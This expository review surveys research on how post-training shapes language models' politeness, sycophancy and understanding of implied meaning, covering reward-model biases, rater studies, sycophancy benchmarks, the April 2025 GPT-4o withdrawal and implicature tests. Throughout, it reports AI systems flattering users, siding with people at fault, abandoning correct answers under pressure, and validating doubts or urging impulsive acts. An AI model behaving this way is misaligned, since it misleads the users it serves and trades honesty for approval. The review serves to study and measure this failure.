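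Every run began with SFT, one pass through the preferred answers, followed by one pass of DPO or PPO. During this second stage, the researchers saved copies of the model (checkpoints) at even intervals. In the PPO runs, an open reward model called ArmoRM scored the answers.

Murthy and colleagues call their two starting models, Qwen and Llama, "base models", but Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained both into finished assistants. The runs therefore show how further preference training changes an assistant, not how a base model changes when it is first tuned. Differences between Qwen and Llama may come from the two companies' post-training as much as from their pretraining.

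Zhao and Hawkins collected answers from base models and their tuned versions, and these could fill part of this gap. To fit the equations to those answers, a researcher would still have to ask each model which phrases match which ratings.

### From answers to weights

Murthy and colleagues used the stories that Yoon and colleagues gave to people, but replaced the scale of zero to three hearts with one of one to five stars. They worded each question in three ways. The first asks what a named speaker would say, as in the original. The second asks "What should I say", like a user consulting an assistant, and the third asks "What would you say", as if the model had tasted the cake. The model was supposed to answer with the letter of one of the eight phrases. When it responded with anything else, GPT-4o matched the response to a phrase or marked it invalid.

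In a separate task, the models answered yes or no to whether a speaker with a given opinion thought the cake was, for example, "not terrible". The researchers used 52 answers for each pairing of phrase and rating to estimate the literal meanings that the equations need. Training might change how a model uses the word "terrible", and without this separate measurement, that change could be mistaken for a change in kindness.

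The researchers then estimated $\alpha$, $\phi$ and the three weights $\omega$ by Bayesian fitting, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter. The fitting program requires counts, so they multiplied each phrase's share by 104 and rounded the result. For example, a share of 0.323 for "not good" as a description of one-star work became 34 answers. The multiplier is 80 per cent of the 130 combinations of stories and names, but the researchers could have chosen another number, and the width of the ranges depends on it. Multiplying by 1,040 would have made the ranges about a third as wide without any new data.

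Comparing these weights between checkpoints is safer than comparing them with the human weights. Social utility is measured in stars, so it can vary by four points here but only by three in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. Murthy and colleagues also dropped the penalty for the extra word in negated phrases, because picking a letter takes a model the same effort whatever the phrase. That seems reasonable for a model, but the penalty affects how often the equations predict "wasn't terrible", and removing it can shift the other estimates.

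### Starting model, data and method

The largest shifts in all four parameters came within the first quarter of preference training. The table summarises the differences between the runs.

| Choice | Difference in the fitted values |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen has a higher informational weight than Llama, a lower presentational weight and generally a lower social weight |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback leads to a higher informational weight, HH-RLHF to a higher social weight |
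| Method | PPO brings φ to about 0.7 in all four runs; under DPO, Qwen's φ is almost 1 and Llama's is lower, though still closer to truth than to kindness |

The two datasets have the effects one would expect, since one emphasises harmlessness and the other emphasises following instructions. Preference training can therefore make the same assistant somewhat kinder or somewhat more informative, depending on the comparisons a developer uses. The informational and social results are not fully independent, though, because the three weights must add up to one.

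The feedback data changed how each model developed, but Qwen and Llama still ended up with different profiles on both collections. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model and its pretraining data "may have an outsized impact" compared with the feedback data or the method. They are right to hedge, because two starting models are too few to show how much models differ in general. They link Qwen's high informational weight to its strength in mathematics, for which Alibaba used a lot of synthetic training text. That is a reasonable guess, but Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so testing it would require versions of one model with more and less mathematical training.

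The effect of the data may also come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than preference training. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, and the checkpoints cover only the preference training after that. HH-RLHF's preferred answers might therefore have made a model kinder before it saw any comparisons. One could separate the two effects by training a model on the preferred answers from one collection and then on the comparisons from the other. Murthy and colleagues raise a different concern, that giving both models the same SFT may have reduced the differences between them, in which case the starting model matters even more than the results show.

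The small difference between DPO and PPO is also hard to interpret. ArmoRM was trained on parts of both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so the two methods learned from overlapping judgments. ArmoRM also scored the answers in all four PPO runs, so the choice of collection in those runs affected the SFT answers and the prompts but not the scoring. This could explain why the two collections produce more similar social weights under PPO, and why $\phi$ is about the same at the end of every PPO run. The penalty for moving away from the reference model was also set much lower in PPO (0.001, against 0.1 in DPO), although the two numbers apply to rewards on different scales.

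### How much to read into φ

Here, $\phi$ is the balance between truth and kindness that a speaker wants to project. It affects the choice of words only through presentational utility, so if a speaker puts no weight on that utility, every value of $\phi$ predicts the same answers.

In the invented zero-heart poem example, the effect of $\phi$ depends heavily on the presentational weight, which is how much Ann cares about her image. With $\alpha$ at 4.47 and the human weights for the combined goal, she says "bad" 40 per cent of the time if she wants to look balanced ($\phi = 0.5$) and 97 per cent of the time if she wants to look truthful ($\phi = 0.9$). If the weights are instead 0.5 on information, 0.45 on Bob's feelings and only 0.05 on her image, the same change in $\phi$ raises her use of "bad" only from 43 to 52 per cent. Qwen's presentational weight is lower than Llama's, so its $\phi$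 of almost 1 may correspond to a smaller difference in behaviour than readers would expect from that value alone.

Taken at face value, 0.7 and 1 are both well above the 0.36 to 0.49 that people projected, depending on their goal. This would mean that preference training left these models putting more weight on looking truthful than people do, even people whose stated aim is to inform. The comparison is at most a hint, because the rating scale differs and the penalty for negation is missing, but it fits Zhao and Hawkins's finding that tuning did not make the default answers of the 70B Llama and Qwen more like their kind answers.

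### What reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model to give scores, so it may start with that model's leanings. If it instead started out neutral and learned everything from human comparisons, PPO should pull different language models towards the same values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the original model's leanings survive the further training.

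The study tested ten open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama 3 and some on Google's Gemma 2. Each model scored single words as answers to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The question had 54 versions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The study used a psychology dictionary to sort the words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

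When ranking words as the best thing, Llama-based reward models placed agency words (about achievement) higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models placed communion words (about relationships) higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The difference is one of degree, because both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words. The average was five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

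The underlying language models show the same difference. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 of the nouns as answers, and found the difference in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions. In these models, the difference in values therefore exists before post-training, and post-training does not remove it. Murthy and colleagues do not have this evidence because their models were already tuned.

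A second method uses the mathematics of preference training in reverse. Given two models, one can calculate the reward that would have turned the first into the second under the KL-penalised objective. It is proportional to the difference between their log probabilities, apart from a constant. The raw difference is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weight it by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ in the first model and $q$ in the second:

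$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

If a token's probability falls from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the raw difference is −6.9 but the weighted score is almost zero. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 gives a weighted score of −0.48. For a change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens in the vocabulary and "Love" scored second-lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size.

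Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps and then persisted. It largely disappeared only with about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and even the largest data set did not close their gap with Llama's.

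The timing resembles that of the politeness runs, with an early shift and then a lasting difference between model families. The PPO runs trained both Qwen and Llama with ArmoRM, one of the ten reward models, which its developers built on Llama 3. This might be why Qwen's $\phi$ was lower under PPO than under DPO, and closer to Llama's. Repeating the PPO runs with reward models built on Gemma and Qwen, all trained on the same comparisons, would show whether the reward model's base model matters.

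The two sets of results disagree, however, on which model family is kinder. Qwen-based reward models favour words about relationships more than Llama-based ones do, but in the politeness task Qwen gives less weight than Llama to the listener's feelings. The Qwen models differ in size (3 and 7 billion parameters), but more likely the results disagree because they measure different things. A model can rate the word "love" above "freedom" and still tell someone that their cake is bad. The reward-model experiments support the general point that preference training starts from existing leanings and often fails to erase them, but they do not support a particular ranking of models by kindness.

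### Commercial models with and without reasoning

Murthy and colleagues also tested commercial models from 2024 and 2025. From each of three companies, they compared a model that answers directly with another that first writes out its reasoning, with a low or medium limit on the length of that reasoning. The pairs were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini.

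Without a stated goal, $\phi$ was higher for the reasoning models than for the models without reasoning, by 0.23 with a low limit and 0.21 with a medium limit. The reasoning models from Anthropic and OpenAI also had a higher informational weight. Claude's social weight was clearly lower with reasoning, but none of the three weights changed significantly for Google's models.

It is doubtful that reasoning itself caused the rise in $\phi$. The rise coincides with a change of model. Within a single model, raising the reasoning limit from low to medium made no significant difference, even for Claude, where the limit went from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Either a little reasoning has the full effect, or the newer models differ for other reasons, such as their preference data. Testing the same model with reasoning on and off would show which explanation is right.

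Instructions had a larger effect. In *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy and Qian (2025) describe the models as often more informative than kind by default, but easily shifted by prompting. $\phi$ rose sharply when the prompt asked for accurate feedback, fell sharply when it asked the model to make someone feel good, and settled in between when it asked for both. People's $\phi$ values moved in the same direction, but only by 0.12.

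Zhao and Hawkins found a similar exaggeration in free writing, where their classifiers could identify the speaker's goal more often from the models' answers than from people's. The prompts may explain some of this effect, because they stated the goal both in the standing instructions, such as "You are an assistant that wants to make someone feel good", and in the question, whereas people read about the goal in the story. Still, a sentence in the prompt probably affects these models' balance between truth and kindness more than the differences between preference datasets do.

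### A possible signature of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put pleasing its user ahead of telling the truth. Murthy and colleagues propose that it can be recognised in the equations by a low $\phi$, a high presentational weight, and low informational and social weights. A speaker with these values gives most weight to *looking* kind and little to informing Bob or to how he feels.

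This pattern appeared in all three commercial families when the prompt asked the model to make someone feel good, and it was clearest when the model could reason. People given the kind goal also projected a fairly low $\phi$, but their social weight was also at its highest. On this reading, people who try to be kind give real weight to the listener's feelings, while the models mostly just appear to.

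The result is less damning than it sounds because the models had been told to put feelings ahead of information. Sycophancy is a problem when nobody has asked for it, and by default the commercial models leaned towards truth.

It is also uncertain whether the choices can distinguish wanting to look kind from being kind. Suppose one version of Ann puts 0.8 on her image, 0.1 on each of the other aims, and wants to look kind ($\phi = 0.1$). A second version puts 0.8 on Bob's feelings, 0.1 on each of the other aims, and wants to look balanced. In the three-phrase example, with $\alpha$ at 4.47, the first calls a zero-heart poem "good" 92 per cent of the time and the second 86 per cent. For better poems, the difference never exceeds eight percentage points. Eight phrases and five ratings give the fitting program more information, but both speakers still mostly give praise, which makes them harder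 to tell apart. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity of the second-order speaker model can make robust estimates difficult.

They suggest applying the method to models deliberately trained to be sycophantic. That would be a better test, particularly if it included a model trained to be warm but accurate. If both kinds of model showed the pattern, it would indicate warmth in general rather than sycophancy. Making the comments anonymous, as in the proposed test of truth-stretching, would also help, since only a speaker who cares mainly about her image should then flatter Bob less.

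## What raters and reward models favour

If preference training makes models more flattering, the most likely reason is that flattering answers earn higher scores. In Zhao and Hawkins's study, human judges chose the model's free-form answer over the human one 66 per cent of the time, but the answers differed in many ways. To find out whether raters and reward models favour courtesy or agreement, researchers have to change one property of an answer and keep the rest the same.

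### Flattering and vague answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five properties: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For flattery, they used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A language model rewrote an answer to each question to make it more flattering, then rewrote that version to remove the flattery. Both answers in each pair were rewrites, so side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out.

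A flattering answer to a question about the benefits of exercise begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" A vague answer reads "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four open reward models, all trained on the same collection of preferences, and three commercial models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). People chose the flattering answer about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often, but the commercial judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Both kinds of model chose vague answers much more often than people did. On the vague pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

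The reward models chose flattering answers at a similar overall rate to people, but they contradicted the majority on 40.6 per cent of the flattery pairs. When people choose the flattering answer half the time, a model that chooses at random disagrees with them on 50 per cent of pairs, so these reward models had learned little about *when* people like flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained them on extra pairs in which the flattering answer always lost. Disagreement with people rose to 44.4 per cent, because the reward models had already been choosing flattery too rarely.

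The commercial judges' preference for flattery matters because developers also train models on synthetic preference data such as UltraFeedback. If the judge that labelled such a dataset favours flattery as much as these three do, a model trained on it will learn to agree more than people want.

### Ratings of one's own conversations

Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters judged replies to opinions that they themselves had not expressed. In the PRISM dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and rated the answers of 21 models. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used these ratings to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further with DPO. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and another also learned a short numerical profile of each user. Since Meta had already post-trained the starting model, the results show what more preference training does to a finished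 assistant.

Two years after the original ratings, 530 of the same people talked to the pooled version, the personalised version, the original model and a model with the user's details in its prompt, without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points higher than the original and the personalised version 5.8 points higher.

GPT-5.4 scored the replies from 1 to 10 on four traits. "Relationship-seeking" means acting as a friend rather than a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences, and "opinionatedness" means taking a clear position instead of hedging. The last column of the table gives the change in a user's rating for each extra point on a trait, with length and the other traits held constant.

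| Trait | Change after preference training | Effect on the user's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | no clear effect |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how much each trait accounts for in the gap of about 7 rating points between the two further-trained models and the other two. The estimates are about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. So users rewarded sycophancy, but rewarded concrete advice about twice as much. These are only associations, because nobody varied the traits independently.

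Length explains much of the rest. The further-trained models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a user would pick a reply by 1.57. The extra 49 characters alone would raise the odds by a factor of about 1.25. The actual factor was 1.31 for the pooled version and 1.46 for the personalised one, so length could account for most of the pooled version's advantage and somewhat more than half of the personalised version's. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled version's advantage shrank greatly, but the personalised version's remained significant.

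Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied reward models trained on PRISM and on a second collection of human preferences. They trained each reward model 25 times on different parts of the data and compared its accuracy on pairs it had and had not seen. They tried to predict these accuracies from 84 features of the answers, including 28 for emotion, four for politeness and three for sycophancy.

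On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour the longer or more complex answer and the one that complied with the request. They had to memorise the exceptions. The sycophancy features made little difference to accuracy on either kind of pair. The one that stood out was accepting the user's framing of a problem, which the reward models did not favour. When only the answer the user preferred accepted the framing, the reward models were markedly less accurate on unseen pairs.

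Politeness was not among the four groups of features that best predicted the gap between seen and unseen pairs on PRISM. This is only weak evidence that politeness doesn't affect preferences, because a preference that a reward model learns equally well from any part of the data would not affect the gap.

Training on PRISM made a model more sycophantic, even though sycophancy mattered little to reward models trained on the same ratings. This may be because the two research groups measured sycophancy differently, or because Kirk and colleagues used DPO, which has no separate reward model. It may also be because longer replies in Kirk and colleagues' data were more sycophantic, so training that favours length could increase sycophancy without favouring sycophancy itself.

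### Saving the user's face

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define social sycophancy as the excessive preservation of the user's positive or negative face. This definition extends the concept of sycophancy to personal advice, where there is often no correct answer for a model to abandon.

Cheng and colleagues gave eight tuned models 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered. GPT-4o then marked whether each answer showed each of four behaviours:

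| Behaviour | People | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting the user without criticism | 22% | 76% |
| Hedged or indirect language | 20% | 87% |
| Suggesting only ways to cope, not to change the situation | 17% | 53% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 60% | 90% |

A fifth measure used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When forum users had judged the poster to be at fault, the models took the poster's side 42 per cent of the time on average. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. Forum users replied that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

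The size of the gap in the table depends partly on the method. GPT-4o gave one mark per answer, so a long answer had more chances to include a comforting sentence than a short one. Most of the human advice came from strangers, who may be blunter than friends, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o's marks seem reliable, since they matched the majority of three human annotators at least 83 per cent of the time.

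A low score on the Reddit measure does not guarantee good judgment either. Given a simple choice of verdicts, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrongly cleared only 18 per cent of the posters at fault, but it blamed 47 per cent of those the forum had cleared.

To look for a cause, Cheng and colleagues applied four of their measures to 1,404 personal requests in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more comforting and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to suggest only ways to cope. Raters seem to have favoured a gentle tone, but not the coping-only advice that often goes with it. The framing result fits Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that reward models did not learn a general preference for accepting the user's framing.

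### Whether base models already flatter

Preference data can reward a habit that a model already has, so researchers also need to measure sycophancy before post-training. They have disagreed since 2022 about whether base models are sycophantic, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute. In the classic test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large base models already agreed with the user, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy, though some later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. Also in 2023, Wei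 and colleagues found that Google's large PaLM base models did agree with users, and that instruction tuning made them agree more.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open model families through every stage of training. They used three tests, all scored so that higher means more sycophantic. The first measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user argues against it. The second is the opinion test, where 50 per cent would be neutral. The third averages several measures from Cheng and colleagues' framework. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the "Final" column includes reinforcement learning with checkable answers. For SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, it includes a merger with an earlier version.

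| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
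| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, since the SFT models already scored at least 92 per cent as high as they did after it. That figure understates the effect of preference training on the opinion test because it includes agreement already present in the base model. For Tülu 3, SFT added 12.7 points and DPO another 7.2, more than a third of the combined increase. OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

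The conclusion is much stronger for social sycophancy. The score rose by 27 to 35 points between the base and SFT models, whereas preference training changed it by between −2.4 and +4.0 points. Among the score's components, comforting and indirect language rose sharply at SFT in every family, but the base models already accepted the user's framing at a high rate.

Comforting and indirect language are also the two behaviours that raters preferred in Cheng and colleagues' data. Much of the SFT data came from commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training, so the models trained on it may have picked up raters' preferences by imitating those answers. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility but could not trace the influence, because the commercial models' training details are secret.

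They also looked in the final models' activations for a direction that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data lay further towards agreement along this direction than the rejected ones. Preference training therefore pushed towards sycophancy, but the SFT stage used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four datasets that lay furthest towards agreement were all SFT datasets.

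### Holding an answer and giving way

A model changes its answer only when the user's remark outweighs the model's confidence in it. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately in 13 open models, using multiple-choice questions with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is B." If $a$ is the model's own answer and $b$ is the one the user suggests, then

$$\text{lead} = \ln p(a) - \ln p(b) \qquad \text{push} = \text{lead before the remark} - \text{lead after it}$$

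The model can switch to $b$ only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent and $b$ 20 per cent, a lead of 1.1. Its tuned version gives them 98 and 0.5 per cent, a lead of 5.3. A remark that pushes both models by 1.5 changes the base model's answer but not the tuned model's.

Post-training made the typical lead about 2 to 20 times as large, so the tuned models switched less often, but they did not give the remark less weight. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (Yao and colleagues, 2026), which compared 56 models from six families, likewise found that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer. The base models already distinguished between sources, with a professor's opinion moving them more than that of a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons, four datasets and five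 pairs of base and released models, the difference went in the same direction before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases.

The effect was different in conversation, when the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answer, but every tuned model gave it up more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. Most released models dropped more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their most certain ones. When the user suggested a particular wrong answer at this point, the tuned models adopted it 61 to 100 per cent of the time.

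The models were already giving way after SFT. Tülu 3 gave way most at that stage, and DPO reduced the habit, while OLMo 2 gave way more after each stage. Yao and colleagues also cite a study in which the habit grew mainly during preference training, so the stage at which it grows probably depends on the training recipe.

In Yang and colleagues' first test, however, the base models gave up correct answers more often than the SFT models. The pressure differed in that test because the user argued for a specific wrong answer, often with invented evidence. The wording may also have mattered, since the prompt for base models ended with "Revised Answer:", which suggests that the answer should change. A base model that is weak at mathematics may also simply get its second attempt wrong.

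*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that most base models follow misleading hints in plain text. In chat format, they rarely answer correctly in the first place, so they have few correct answers to give up. This may help explain a result in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), where four of five base models changed their answers only 0.2 to 4 per cent as often as their tuned versions. The exception was Qwen, whose developers had used earlier tuned models to filter and write some of its pretraining text.

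*Many Biases, One Circuit* also reports that fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, with no misleading hints in them, was enough to make it give way in chat format. Nobody had rewarded the model for agreeing, so it seems to have carried the tendency over from pretraining into its role as an assistant.

Measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B also support this. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The ten early heads with the strongest effect in the tuned model also had an effect in the base model, but less than half as large, so post-training apparently strengthened an existing mechanism.

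### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy may arise without preference training, but the wrong reward signals can make it much worse. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

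OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes, including to how the model used memory and recent data. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If so, reward signals can either restrain or encourage sycophancy, and the effect of preference training depends on which signals a developer uses and how it weights them. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the new signal may not be the only cause, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

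OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the standard tests measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The company sided with the users and later said this was "the wrong call".

Users who press thumbs-up are judging replies to themselves, as PRISM's participants were, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters judged replies to somebody else, so their own face was not at stake. That could explain why those raters did not favour flattery, although the flattery in that experiment was also unusually crude. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by asking people to rate the same kinds of flattering and plain replies, some to their own opinions and some to a stranger's.

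In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawal, OpenAI says the model's default personality should be useful, supportive and respectful of different values and experience. It acknowledges that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects, and that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before each launch and to holding back a model whose personality causes concern, even if users in a trial prefer it.

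## Working out what a speaker means

Users are polite too, and an assistant that takes them literally will miss part of what they want. Suppose Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he replies, "I have to work." Esther has to infer that he isn't coming. Linguists call such an unstated meaning an implicature. Juan's reply is a hint in Brown and Levinson's sense, and it spares Esther a direct refusal.

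### The yes-or-no test

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested whether language models can work out an implied answer, as Esther does. They used 600 exchanges in which the reply implies either yes or no. They gave each exchange two endings, "which means no" and "which means yes", and counted a model as correct if it assigned the higher probability to the right one. Guessing would score 50 per cent on average, and people averaged 86.2 per cent.

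The clearest comparison is between two matched models with 52 billion parameters from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The scores are averages over six wordings of the prompt.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Cohere base model | Cohere tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 60.2% |
| One | 63.0% | 72.8% |
| Five | 65.1% | 75.4% |

Ruis and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning matters greatly for understanding implicature if each training example has its own instruction. Models tuned on ordinary dialogue, or with one instruction for a whole dataset, did no better than base models. OpenAI's tuned models scored between 71 and 82 per cent without examples in the prompt, but the company had not published how it trained them, so much of the evidence for the conclusion comes from the Cohere pair.

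That pair hardly differs until the prompt contains a solved example. One example is unlikely to teach a model what implicature is. When Ruis and colleagues gave the examples random answers, the tuned model did just as well, so the examples seem mainly to show what form the answer should take.

Suppose a model finds "yes" three times as likely as "no" before it reads Juan's reply, and only 1.5 times as likely afterwards. The reply has moved the model towards "no", the right answer, but the test still marks it wrong because "yes" remains more likely. Ruis and colleagues suspect that such poor calibration explains the tuned model's weak start. The base model may have the same problem and benefit less from the examples, since instruction tuning is partly practice in doing tasks in the requested form. Some of the ten-point gap could therefore exist because the tuned model is better at handling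 the test, rather than at understanding Juan.

Replies that depend on context were often harder to interpret, for both people and models. "Some", in reply to "You know all these people?", means "not all" in almost any context. But "I've gotta get up early", in reply to the offer of a nightcap, is a refusal only because staying up late would be a bad idea. Most polite refusals depend on context in this way. The tuned Cohere model did about as well as GPT-4 on such replies, and GPT-4's higher overall score came mostly from replies like "Some".

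### Newer base models on the same test

Yu and colleagues later gave the test, without solved examples, to base models with much more pretraining:

| Base model | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2022 result) | 175 billion | 57.7% |
| OPT (2022 result) | 13 billion | 61.0% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 67.3% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 69.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 71.7% |
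| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 70.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 75.5% |

Ruis and colleagues estimated from GPT-3's improvement with size that a base model of its kind would need 642 billion parameters to match people. OLMo 2 7B has one twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters and scores 14 points higher. The amount and quality of the pretraining text evidently matter as much as size. The 32B model does as well without examples as Cohere's tuned model did with five, and slightly better than ChatGPT did in the original study. Base models now have an ability that seemed to require instruction tuning in 2022.

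Part of the improvement may have other causes. The exchanges have been public since 2020, so newer models may have been trained on them, and the developers of both families mixed instructions into pretraining. Models can also answer correctly without using the reply. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got every item about "some" and "all" right when the researchers withheld the speaker's words. Ruis and colleagues looked for cues in their test that would allow such shortcuts and found none, so this problem is probably smaller there.

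The rerun weakens the claim that models need tuning to understand implicature, but it covers only base models, so it doesn't measure how much they would still improve with tuning.

### Two replies about a ladder

For their main experiment, Yu and colleagues wanted something less crude than yes or no. They built a dataset called ALTPRAG, in which a model reads two replies with much the same content and explains why a speaker might choose one of them. The situations come from earlier tests, including *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022). GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations, and three of the researchers checked them. They kept only the 650 pairs that all three approved, about half of the total. Each pair appears twice, once for each reply, which gives 1,300 items. This is one of them:

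| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | A house painter with a heavy tray of paints can't get past a small ladder on the pavement. He calls to his brother, "Can you move the ladder?" |
| Reply to explain | "Sure thing, I'll get it out of your way right now." |
| Alternative reply | "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." |
| Reference explanation | The reply agrees directly and eagerly. A speaker might prefer it because it shows readiness to help and adds nothing unnecessary when the matter is urgent. |

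All three versions of OLMo 2 7B identified the brother's willingness to help. The base model also described his reply as more direct, but described the alternative as "not necessarily offering to help", although the alternative contains the words "I'll move it now". The SFT model wrote that the reply showed eagerness and suited a situation where time was short, but did not discuss the alternative. The DPO model discussed both, noting that the alternative acknowledges an oversight before offering to fix it and that the chosen reply makes the brother look more helpful.

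GPT-4.1 scored the explanations from 1 to 10 against the references. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and DPO models generally reached 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from different stages of training. The table shows how often it preferred the later stage.

| Model | SFT over base | DPO over SFT | DPO over base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73% | 80% | 89% |
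| OLMo 2 13B | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE (7B, of which 1B active) | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Tülu 3 | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with Tülu 3 | 61% | 90% | 89% |

The exception is OLMo 2 32B, whose explanations got worse after SFT. With 650 distinct pairs of replies, the result is more than three standard errors from an even split, so the choice of items is unlikely to explain it. All six models were post-trained with recipes from the Allen Institute for AI, so another developer's SFT might have a different effect.

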